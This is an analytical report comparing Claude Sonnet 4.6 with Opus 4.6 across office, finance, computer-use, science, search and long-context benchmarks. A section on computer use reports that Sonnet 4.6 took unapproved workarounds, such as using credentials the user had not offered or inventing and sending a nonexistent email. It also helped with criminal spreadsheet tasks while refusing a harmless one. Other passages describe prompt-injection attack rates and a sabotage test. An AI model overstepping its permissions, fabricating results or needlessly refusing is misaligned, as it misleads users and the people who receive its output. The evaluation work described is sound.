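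Anthropic did not publish the details needed to judge how much weight the 59% deserves. It did not say how many users or comparisons there were, how it chose the users, whether they knew which model they were using, whether both models did the same tasks, or at what effort they ran. Some of the users may have been its own staff, since Anthropic has written that Claude Code's early development relied on feedback from employees as well as outside users. If the figure came from 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 69%, which includes an even split. With 1,000, it would run from about 56% to 62%. The 70% preference over Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence of a real preference, because even with 100 comparisons the interval would be clearly above 50%.

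## Could it do the office work that had needed an Opus model?

Sonnet 4.6 could do most of the office work that had needed an Opus model. On GDPval-AA, the broadest test of office work in Anthropic's results, it tied with Opus 4.6 and clearly beat Opus 4.5, which is probably the model Anthropic meant in its claim. It also came within a fraction of a point of Opus 4.6 at operating a desktop computer. Opus 4.6 was still better at building financial spreadsheets and presentations, and Sonnet 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to improvise when an on-screen task was impossible.

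### How GDPval-AA works

The tasks come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within those sectors, it selects 44 occupations that are done mostly on computers and earn the most in total wages. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. An average task would take the expert about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. Anthropic's phrase "real-world, economically valuable office tasks" nearly repeats the paper's subtitle, so these tasks are a natural test of the claim.

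GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of the test. The company gives each model the request and the files, along with a shell (a command line for running programs) and web access. The model works alone for up to 100 turns inside Stirrup, the company's harness, and produces finished files such as a PDF, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A judge compares two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and picks a winner or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis uses many of these verdicts to calculate an Elo rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players from their results.

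In a typical task from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the model plays the regional director of meat and seafood departments in a chain of shops. Each shop has a 24-foot-long refrigerated glass case, which staff fill from end to end with metal pans 6 or 8 inches wide. The director wants a simple Excel tool for planning what goes where. It must show every pan, let the user change a pan's width and describe its contents, and calculate how much of the case is full. It must also print well and include a page of instructions for people who barely know Excel.

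The arithmetic is easy: 24 feet is 288 inches, enough for 48 six-inch pans or 36 eight-inch ones. It is harder to make a workbook that a butcher could use, because one that looks neat can still go wrong when someone changes a pan from 6 inches to 8. According to Artificial Analysis, the judge in the current version of the test receives office documents as text and images, so it might miss a fault that appears only when someone uses the spreadsheet. Other tasks, including a stage plan for a touring band and a daily task list for an electronics shop, are office work in a slightly broader sense than usual.

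### Who judges the work

OpenAI had professionals from the relevant occupation compare the files, and each comparison took them over an hour. When Sonnet 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis used another AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for all the judging, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

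The founders of Artificial Analysis said in an interview, *Artificial Analysis*, that they had tested Gemini extensively and found no bias towards its own work. Such a bias would hardly affect a comparison of two Claude models anyway, but the weight Gemini gives to appearance could. When human experts graded the original test, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. If Gemini gives appearance more weight than a client would, it could rank the models differently.

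Some verdicts will also be wrong. Human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Those figures don't cover Gemini 3 Pro, but it presumably makes mistakes too, and random mistakes make models look more alike than they are. If a judge picked the wrong winner at random in one contest out of five, a model that deserved to win 60% of its contests would win only 56%. Gemini 3 Pro was rated only 1201 on this leaderboard, far below the newest Claude models, although picking the better of two spreadsheets may be easier than making one. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a panel of three judges in June 2026, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru.

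### The ratings

The difference between two Elo ratings gives an expected win rate:

Expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

Here d is the first model's rating minus the second's. Sonnet 4.6 was rated 1633 and Opus 4.6 was rated 1606, so d is 27 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.856), or 54%. At that rate, the judge would prefer Sonnet's work on about 119 of 220 tasks and Opus's on about 101, assuming no ties. The table gives the same calculation for the older models, with the confidence intervals that Artificial Analysis published in March.

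| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Sonnet 4.6's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1633 | 1591 to 1672 | |
| Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 1570 to 1648 | 54% |
| Opus 4.5 | 1416 | 1384 to 1449 | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1276 | 1245 to 1312 | 89% |

Artificial Analysis called Sonnet 4.6 the new leader but noted that it was within the confidence interval of Opus 4.6. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, Sonnet's true win rate against Opus 4.6 could be between about 46% and 62%, so the result is a tie. Sonnet's lead over Opus 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

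Which model is ahead also depends on the settings. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 earned these ratings with adaptive thinking at max effort, where Sonnet used many more tokens than Opus. With thinking off and effort at high, they tied again, but Opus was ahead, at 1579 to Sonnet's 1553. The extra thinking and effort raised Sonnet's rating by 80 points and Opus's by only 27.

Even at low effort and without thinking, Sonnet 4.6 rated 1440, about level with Opus 4.5 at 1416. An office that had been paying for Opus 4.5 could therefore have switched to Sonnet 4.6 on its cheapest setting and expected work of about the same quality. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.6 could do work that had previously needed an Opus model.

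Anthropic's table slightly exaggerates Sonnet 4.6's improvement over Sonnet 4.5. It lists Sonnet 4.5's rating with reasoning on, 1276, but that model did better with reasoning off, at 1319. Sonnet 4.6's expected win rate against Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off is 86%. For Opus 4.5, the table gives the higher of the two ratings, so that comparison doesn't exaggerate how well Sonnet 4.6 did.

Ratings change as new models join the leaderboard and comparisons accumulate. On 1 July 2026, Sonnet 4.6 was rated 1676 and Opus 4.6 was rated 1619 on the same scale, according to systems-analysis.ru. That 57-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 58%. It is hard to explain by chance alone, so Sonnet may have had a small real advantage in this test at max effort.

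Neither model's rating shows how its work compares with a professional's, because the February leaderboard had no human entry. Artificial Analysis fixed the scale by setting one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 1000. The closest human comparison comes from the original study, in which experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks. Later Claude models would probably do better.

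The test also has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show which model a lawyer or a nurse should choose. People using Anthropic's app may get different results from those in Stirrup. Opus 4.5 with reasoning rated 1400 in Stirrup but 1319 when Artificial Analysis tested it through a Pro subscription.

### Finance: finding facts and building models

Anthropic reported two tests of financial work, and they put Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders.

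Finance Agent is a public test from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The model has to answer research questions using the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which involves finding the right filing, picking out the relevant figures and working out the answer. Vals AI ran the test itself, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.3% at its max thinking setting and 61.4% at high, while Opus 4.6 scored 60.05%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 58.5%.

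Anthropic listed no margin of error for these scores. On a 500-question test, for example, each score would have a standard error of about two points, so a three-point lead would be suggestive at most. We can fairly conclude that Sonnet 4.6 was at least close to Opus 4.6 at this work. Anthropic gave no score for Sonnet 4.5, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the new model closed.

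Real-World Finance is Anthropic's own test of about 50 difficult tasks from investment banking, private equity, hedge funds and corporate finance. The model has to do the research and analysis and produce a finished file. About 80% of the tasks call for a spreadsheet, 13% for a slide deck and 7% for a Word document. Opus 4.6 scored highest among the Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5.

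The most likely reason for the different order is that the tests require different skills. Finance Agent questions have right or wrong answers, and much of the work is searching. Sonnet 4.6 was good at searching. It also scored highest of the models Anthropic compared on DeepSearchQA, which requires compiling complete lists of answers from many sources.

The spreadsheets in Real-World Finance have many parts that must agree. One kind of task is a discounted cash flow model, which estimates what a company is worth today from forecasts of the cash it will produce. Each year's forecast builds on the year before, so an early mistake spreads. Entering 6% growth instead of 5% makes cash flow in the tenth year about 10% too high, which raises the valuation. Graders also score the file's presentation and completeness. Opus's lead here fits Anthropic's advice to reserve it for work that has to be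 exactly right.

Other explanations are possible. Fifty tasks is a small sample, and Anthropic graded them using rubrics (lists of criteria) and preferences between outputs, so some of the grading is subjective. No outside organisation has validated the test. It covers only four areas of finance and does not directly measure accounting, treasury work or regulatory compliance, so it is less informative for an accountant than for an investment banker.

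Both finance results still support the narrower reading of Anthropic's claim. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the harder test, which involved producing files, and better than even Opus 4.6 on the research test.

### Operating a computer

Much office work happens in programs that other software can't easily connect to. Anthropic presented computer use as the solution. The model looks at the screen, moves the mouse and types, as a person would.

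| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 61.4% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 98% |
| WebArena | 58.5% | 65.6% | 68.0% | 75% |

OSWorld-Verified has hundreds of tasks on a simulated computer with ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. The model might have to edit a document or sort files, using at most 100 actions. Anthropic averaged five runs and found Sonnet 4.6 practically level with Opus 4.6 and well ahead of Opus 4.5, which scored 66.3%.

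WebArena tests a model on copies of realistic websites, such as online shops and content management tools. The model can read a page's underlying structure as well as see a screenshot. Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 (65.3%) and 2.4 points below Opus 4.6. These scores are fair comparisons between Claude models, but less so with other companies' published results, because Anthropic changed part of the official grader.

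Faults in the test may partly explain that difference. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the full set of WebArena-Verified, a revision whose developers rechecked every task, reference answer and grading rule. Anthropic did not make the same claim for the hard subset of 258 problems. Together, the three results show that the two models are about equally skilled.

Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in skill but was still unreliable, failing more than a quarter of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. If its chance of success were the same each time, it would complete three such tasks in a row only 38% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the model "still lags behind the most skilled humans" at using computers, but said early users were seeing human-level ability on some jobs, such as filling out a multi-step web form.

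### How it behaved at the controls

Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse when it controlled a screen than when it worked with text and tools. To see what it would do when stuck, Anthropic altered some computer tasks so that the proper solution was impossible but an obviously unwanted shortcut was available, such as using login details that the user had not offered. The right response is to stop and ask the user.

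Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models, including Opus 4.6, to work around a problem without asking. When the user told it to forward an email that did not exist, it occasionally wrote one from invented information and sent it. In an office, that could be worse than failing outright, because the recipient has no reason to doubt the message and the user may think the job is done.

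Sonnet 4.6 used far fewer of these workarounds when Anthropic added a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that discouraged them. The same approach worked less well on Opus 4.6. A company could therefore avoid much of the trouble by giving Sonnet such instructions, but anyone who uses it without them will see more workarounds.

Its judgement about what to help with was also uneven. In small-scale simulations, Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks that plainly served criminal businesses, including organ theft and human trafficking, although it would refuse the same tasks outside a screen-based setting. It also refused some harmless work, in one case declining to open a company's protected personnel files even though the user had supplied the password. On a separate test of harmful computer tasks, however, it refused 99.4% of requests, against 88.3% for Opus 4.6.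 The lapses may therefore occur mainly in work that looks like routine data entry.

An agent that reads web pages and emails also faces prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. A hidden line in an email, for example, might tell the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. Anthropic tested the models against attackers that adjust their wording after each failure. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

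| Setting | What counts as one case | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | A single attempt | 41.8% | 12.0% | 17.8% |
| Desktop | A goal, with up to 200 attempts | 92.9% | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Browser | A scenario, with 10 attempts | 54.2% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks much better than Sonnet 4.5 and at least as well as Opus 4.6, but its apparent lead over Opus rests on few cases. The desktop percentages for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 goals and that attackers reached six of them against Sonnet and 11 against Opus. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the figures were 50.0% for Sonnet and 57.1% for Opus, a difference of one goal. In the browser, they were 1.3% and 2.1%, or five and eight of 389 scenarios.

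The risk depends more on the setting than on the model. The browser and desktop figures come from different tests and attackers, so they can be compared only roughly. On a desktop, a persistent attacker could attack either model successfully about half the time, even with safeguards. An office that lets Sonnet 4.6 read outside email on a computer that also holds confidential files would take much the same risk if it used Opus 4.6 instead.

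### Work the tests leave out

In GDPval, the model gets one precise request with all the context it needs and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since in real work, figuring out what the task is often takes effort. When they gave models less context in a separate experiment, performance fell. That experiment predates Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether the two would still tie if the requests were vague.

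They also excluded tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software or communication between people. This leaves out a large part of many office jobs. A manager may know that the finance director dislikes pie charts, or that last year's sales figures include a customer who has since left. People rarely include such details in a request, and without them a model could produce a polished report that the office can't use.

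The finance tests have the same gap. Anthropic noted that its Real-World Finance scores measure a single pass, while most analysts refine a document with the model over several rounds. Single-pass scoring could favour either model. If Sonnet's first draft has a few more mistakes but it corrects them readily, the difference would shrink after a round of comments. Early customers told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.6 needed fewer rounds than previous models to reach a usable result, but Anthropic chose which customers' reports to pass on and gave no figures.

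The most important thing an Elo rating leaves out is probably how much harm a wrong deliverable does. It counts every loss the same, so a model loses as many points when its spreadsheet is rejected for narrow columns as when it is rejected for understating a company's debt by half. If both spreadsheets in a pair are wrong, one of them can still win. Two models with equal ratings could therefore differ in how often they make a serious mistake.

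Anthropic warned that the finance files might not be ready to use without human review, particularly when the stakes are high. The hour that OpenAI's experts needed for each comparison suggests that such review takes time. The cost of that time also affects which model is cheaper overall. If finding and fixing a serious error takes $100 of staff time, a model that makes one fewer such error per hundred tasks saves $1 a task, which could exceed the price difference between Sonnet and Opus on a short job.

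## Where did Opus 4.6 stay clearly ahead?

Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 by about 7 to 12 percentage points on abstract puzzles, expert questions answered without reference material, open-ended biology problems and searches for obscure facts on the web. Sonnet 4.6 still scored far above Sonnet 4.5 on nearly all of these tests, and above Opus 4.5 on most. On much of the programming and computer work, Opus 4.6 led by only one or two points.

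### Puzzles and expert questions

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6's lead, in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 13.6% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 10.5 | 81% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 17.7% | 33.2% | 40.0% | 6.8 | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 33.6% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 4.0 | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.4% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 1.4 | 82% |
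| MMMLU | 89.5% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 1.8 | −13% |

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The model has to apply that rule to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, ran both Claude models on puzzles it keeps private, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

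Sonnet 4.6 solved more than four times as many of these puzzles as Sonnet 4.5, but was still 10.5 points behind Opus 4.6. At high effort the gap was 8.8 points, with Sonnet at 60.4% and Opus at 69.2%. Anthropic found that Opus used its full allowance of thinking tokens at every effort level, which is why its scores hardly changed between levels. Opus also led on the easier ARC-AGI-1, by 94.0% to 86.5%, although Opus had been trained on that test's public puzzles.

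The share of the gap closed is a steadier measure on ARC-AGI-2 than on SWE-bench Verified because the gap is much wider. If Sonnet 4.5 had scored five points higher, the share would have fallen only from 81% to 79%.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult academic questions, some with images. Opus 4.6 answered about 170 more of them correctly than Sonnet 4.6 without tools, and about 100 more when both models could search the web, open pages and run code. To keep the models from finding the answers online, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had Sonnet 4.5 flag suspicious transcripts, and staff checked these and marked confirmed cases wrong.

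Opus 4.6's lead without tools is more secure than its lead with them. In June 2026 Anthropic published new scores for Sonnet 4.6 from a different set-up, with a lower limit on total tokens and Opus 4.6 as the grader. Sonnet scored 34.6% without tools and 46.8% with them. These scores differ from the earlier ones by one or two points, which is small compared with the 6.8-point lead without tools but large compared with the 4.0-point lead with them.

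Opus was barely ahead on GPQA Diamond, by about three of the test's 198 questions. These are multiple-choice science questions that experts in the field answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 93.2%, so there was little room left for strong models to differ.

MMMLU is the one test in the table on which Sonnet 4.6 did not improve on Sonnet 4.5. It covers 57 academic subjects in 14 languages other than English. On Global MMLU, a related test in 42 languages, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.7%, compared with 87.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90.1% for Opus 4.6. Most of Sonnet's gain came from languages with little online text, such as Yoruba, where its score rose from 73.2% to 80.3%. In English, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.9%, slightly below Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had limited Sonnet 4.5 to 1,024 tokens of thinking. Sonnet 4.6 was much better than Sonnet 4.5 at solving hard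 problems, but it seems to have had about the same general academic knowledge.

The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Opus scored 99.8% and Sonnet 95.6% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, but Anthropic suspected that memorised answers had inflated both scores. The USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, which has six questions requiring full proofs, avoids that problem because it took place after both models came out. Anthropic's June report gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 55.0%, while *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, lists Opus 4.6 at 42.3%.

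The two scores may not be comparable, so the reversal may not be real. Other AI models graded the proofs, and in June the final mark was the lowest of three judges' marks. A different panel of judges could have marked Opus more harshly. The difference is also only about three quarters of one problem. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Opus was better at every kind of difficult reasoning.

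### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic's specialists wrote a set of life-science tests for Opus 4.6 and reused them for Sonnet 4.6. The models could run code and install software but did not use extended thinking.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPipelineBench | 19.3% | 52.1% | 53.1% | 97% |
| BioMysteryBench | 34.7% | 50.4% | 61.5% | 59% |
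| Phylogenetics | 33.8% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 56% |
| Organic chemistry | 31.2% | 48.4% | 53.9% | 76% |
| Structural biology, multiple choice | 70.9% | 85.3% | 88.3% | 83% |
| Structural biology, open-ended | 17.9% | 24.7% | 28.4% | 65% |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare, because both tests involve analysing biological data with a computer. In BioPipelineBench, the model has to carry out standard analyses, such as assembling the genomes of the many microbes in one sample. Sonnet 4.6 was one point behind Opus 4.6 on this test. In BioMysteryBench, the model gets unprocessed data and a question, such as which virus infected a sample or which gene someone had switched off, and has to decide for itself which analyses would reveal the answer. Sonnet was 11 points behind on this test.

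Opus 4.6 also outperformed Anthropic's human expert baseline on BioMysteryBench. Anthropic did not report the same of Sonnet 4.6, which scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.5 (48.8%).

Opus had its largest lead in the table on phylogenetics, the study of how species or genes are related by descent. The questions involve calculations about evolutionary trees and reading tree diagrams. Sonnet's lower score probably doesn't reflect a general weakness in reading scientific images, because the two models scored about the same on FigQA, a test of interpreting figures from biology papers. Sonnet scored 58.8% and Opus 58.0%, or 77.1% and 78.3% when they could zoom in by cropping the images.

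Sonnet also did about as well as Opus where the method was set in advance. On MedCalc-Bench, the model reads a patient's notes, picks out the relevant measurements and calculates a medical score, using Python for the arithmetic. Sonnet got 86.2% right and Opus 85.2%.

These results only roughly fit the idea that Opus's advantage grows when a model has to work out how to approach a problem. The organic chemistry test includes both routine conversions between chemical notations and the design of multi-step syntheses, but Anthropic gave a single score for the whole test. Anthropic has not released its life-science tests, so outsiders cannot check which questions Sonnet missed.

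### Searching the web

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01%. Sonnet failed about 329 questions, 60% more than the roughly 206 that Opus failed. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as "well ahead of the previous Sonnet model" on this test.

Both scores are slightly lower than the ones Anthropic first published. Answers to some questions have leaked onto the web, and a model that finds one can copy it instead of doing the research. In March 2026 Anthropic rechecked its best single-agent runs with a better detection program. It found nine such cases for Sonnet and three for Opus that the original check had missed, and marked those answers wrong. The original scores were 74.72% for Sonnet and 83.97% for Opus, so the correction widened Opus's lead from about 9.3 points to 9.7.

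Marking these answers wrong without rerunning the questions was a little harsh, since a model might have solved some of them without using the leaks. For a separate version of the test, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions it had flagged. Opus answered eight of its 11 correctly, and Sonnet five of its 11. The main version had only 12 such answers, too few to erase Opus's lead of more than 120 questions however they were scored.

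In that separate version, one agent divides up the task and delegates all the searching to other agents. Sonnet scored 82.07% this way and Opus 86.57%, so Opus's lead shrank to 4.5 points. A team of Sonnet agents was nearly as accurate as a single Opus agent.

Sonnet also improved when it could search for longer. It scored 64.7% with a limit of one million tokens per question, 69.7% with three million and 74.0% with ten million. Raising the limit tenfold added about nine points, but Sonnet still trailed Opus by roughly the same amount. With the newer set-up Anthropic used in June, Sonnet 4.6 reached 76.2%, 7.5 points below Opus's corrected score.

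Opus also led on DeepSearchQA, which tests whether a model can compile a complete list of answers without including wrong ones. As a single agent, Opus scored 91.3%, according to Anthropic's earlier card for it, and Sonnet scored 89.2%. With several agents, Opus led by 92.5% to 91.1%. Anthropic nevertheless called Sonnet's result state of the art. The Sonnet card makes the same claim about BrowseComp, where it is plainly wrong, in a sentence almost identical to one in the Opus card. Anthropic probably copied the sentence and changed only the model's name.

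A two-point difference on DeepSearchQA is small, especially as some of the Opus scores came from single runs. This and Sonnet's good result on Finance Agent suggest that Sonnet was about as good as Opus at collecting information when it was fairly clear where to look. Opus was better at finding a fact when the question gave little idea of where to start.

### Very long prompts

A model can accept a million tokens without using them well. Anthropic noted that users often complain of "context rot", where models tend to perform worse as a conversation gets longer. Two tests of this gave opposite results.

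In MRCR v2, a very long conversation contains several nearly identical requests. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the same subject eight times, and the model would then have to reproduce the fourth poem. The score measures how closely its answer matches the original. A similar office task would be finding the fourth draft of a clause in the records of a long negotiation.

GraphWalks fills the prompt with a network of points joined by one-way links, with a meaningless code as each point's name. In the breadth-first search version, the model gets a starting point and has to list every point exactly a given number of steps away. This is a little like tracing which parts of a large program depend on one another.

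The table gives the scores with 64,000 tokens of extended thinking, which is the only setting that Anthropic reported for all three models.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 10.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 98% |
| MRCR v2, about 500,000 to 1 million tokens | 18.5 | 65.1 | 78.3 | 78% |
| GraphWalks breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 44.9 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 168% |
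| GraphWalks breadth-first search, full set of long problems | 25.6 | 68.4 | 41.2 | 274% |

On MRCR v2, Sonnet 4.6 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the shorter prompts but fell 13 points behind on the longest ones. At max effort, that gap was about 10 points, with Sonnet at 65.8 and Opus at 76.0. Sonnet 4.5 could hardly do the task at either length.

Much of Opus's lead may come from prompts that no customer could have sent. Some problems in the longest group exceed the one-million-token limit, and Anthropic ran them using an internal setting. On the problems that fit within the limit, Anthropic measured Sonnet at 71.3 with 64,000 tokens of thinking and 77.8 at max effort. Opus's scores on the problems that fit were within one point of its scores on the full set, or about 78 and 76 at the same two settings. The two models were therefore about level at max effort. Sonnet's smaller sets had only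 54 and 29 problems, so neither comparison is precise.

Sonnet's lead on GraphWalks is larger and holds at both lengths. At max effort, it scored 73.8 in breadth-first search on the full set, against 38.7 for Opus. It also led by 86.4 to 72.0 on the version that asks for every point linking directly to a given one. Half of the problems in the full set were too long for customers to send, but Sonnet led by 11 points in breadth-first search on those that fit.

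Anthropic did not explain why Sonnet did so much better at this. Twelve days earlier, the company had called Opus 4.6 its best model for long problems of this kind. For very long documents, Opus was the safer choice mainly when the task was to pick out one passage among many similar ones.

### The release assessment

Anthropic judged Sonnet 4.6 to be "generally below" Opus 4.6 while deciding which safety measures Sonnet needed, so the judgement relied heavily on tests of dangerous abilities. On the automated tests used for that decision, Anthropic found that Sonnet scored at or below Opus's level.

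Sonnet 4.6 scored below earlier Claude models on every test related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was also weaker than Opus 4.6 on the main test of whether a model could secretly sabotage its users' work. But the two were close in computer security. On CyberGym, where models try to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, Sonnet scored 65.2% and Opus 66.6%, compared with 29.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

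Anthropic also considered whether Sonnet could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Sonnet passed most of the early-warning tests for this ability, though it did worse than Opus. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet would lack the "broad, coherent, collaborative problem-solving skills" that the job requires. That conclusion rested partly on judgement, because both models were approaching the limits of what the tests could measure.

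A weaker Sonnet meant less testing, but Anthropic counted the best score achieved by any of several versions saved during training, so the result didn't come from choosing an unusually weak one. The capability test results are also mostly consistent with the judgement, and the word "generally" allows for exceptions such as GraphWalks.

### Possible reasons for the lead

Anthropic does not disclose the size of either model, but Opus 4.6 may be the larger one. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns during training. Larger models tend to retain more facts. They also tend to cost more to run, which would fit Opus's higher price, though there could be other reasons for that price.

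Some of the results are consistent with a difference in size. Opus's lead on Humanity's Last Exam shrank when the models could look things up, as it would if Opus knew more. Sonnet's scores for general academic knowledge hardly changed between versions, while its scores for reasoning rose sharply. Opus also kept its lead in biology with extended thinking off, so that lead didn't depend on long written reasoning. But none of this is direct evidence of size. Tools could also have helped Sonnet more because they made up for weaker reasoning, and the knowledge tests left little room for improvement.

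Size explains other results less well. Sonnet beat Opus by 27 points or more on the longest GraphWalks problems, which should not have happened if size decided how well a model handles difficult material. Training may have prepared the two models differently for particular tasks. Anthropic wrote that it used similar training methods for both, but the data, the amount of training and the skills emphasised could still have differed.

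Training can change scores by more than the difference between these two models. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% about ten weeks later at the same price. That 31-point rise is three times Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Opus grew between those versions. If it stayed about the same size, better training produced most of the improvement, and a difference in training could also explain Opus's lead over Sonnet.

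## Did outside testers find the same narrow gap?

Like Anthropic, outside testers mostly found Sonnet 4.6 a little behind Opus 4.6. In some of their comparisons the gap was wider than Anthropic reported, especially when the models had to recall facts or work in software that Anthropic had not made.

### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. When Sonnet 4.6 came out, the index had ten tests in four equally weighted categories.

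| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce files for 220 professional tasks |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Guide simulated customers through phone and data repairs |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete 44 jobs at a command line |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for steps in scientific research problems |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions |
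| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished, research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 6,000 factual questions, with a penalty for false answers |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |

Artificial Analysis scored Opus 4.6 at 53, Sonnet 4.6 at 51 and Sonnet 4.5 at 43, so Sonnet 4.6 closed 80% of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These scores are rounded to whole points, so the exact share could be from 70% to 90%.

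One generation earlier, Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by seven points, which puts Opus 4.5 at about 50, slightly below Sonnet 4.6. The gap shrank to two points partly because Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, while the two 4.6 models came out almost together.

Opus's two-point lead is probably more than noise. Artificial Analysis estimates the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Even with a full point of uncertainty in each score, the lead would be 2 ± 1.4 points. But this interval covers only repeated runs of the same ten tests. Sonnet 4.6 led on GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench Hard, so Opus's average lead on the other eight must have been more than two points. A different selection of tests, such as one with more office work, might have put Sonnet first.

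Sonnet's lead on Terminal-Bench Hard also depends on whether Opus had thinking turned on. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) gives Opus 49% with thinking off and 46% with thinking on at max effort. Sonnet scored 53%, so it leads by four points over Opus with thinking off and seven with it on.

The index is independent in that Artificial Analysis chose and ran the tests, but most of the questions were public, and developers can train models to do well on those. To make this harder, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private test sets from 20% in June to 40% in September.

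### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, and it ranks the models in the same order. Opus 4.6 has 156 points, Sonnet 4.6 has 153 and Opus 4.5 has 152. The individual results Epoch AI lists vary much more than these combined scores.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 36% | 47% | 11 |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 16% | 25% | 9 |
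| OTIS Mock AIME | 86% | 94% | 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 79% | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 91% | 4 |
| Chess Puzzles | 23% | 21% | −2 |

In Anthropic's published scores, Opus led by 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found a gap about three times as wide on both. Neither result means much alone, since four points on GPQA Diamond is about eight questions, and a single run of SWE-bench Verified can easily be off by a few points. Still, both suggest that Anthropic's figures may slightly understate Opus's lead.

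SimpleQA Verified tests what a model remembers by asking short factual questions. Opus 4.5 scored 46%, almost the same as Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored ten points lower, even though it was level with Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's overall index. This gap is better evidence than Anthropic's academic tests that the Opus models store more facts, and it fits the guess that they are larger.

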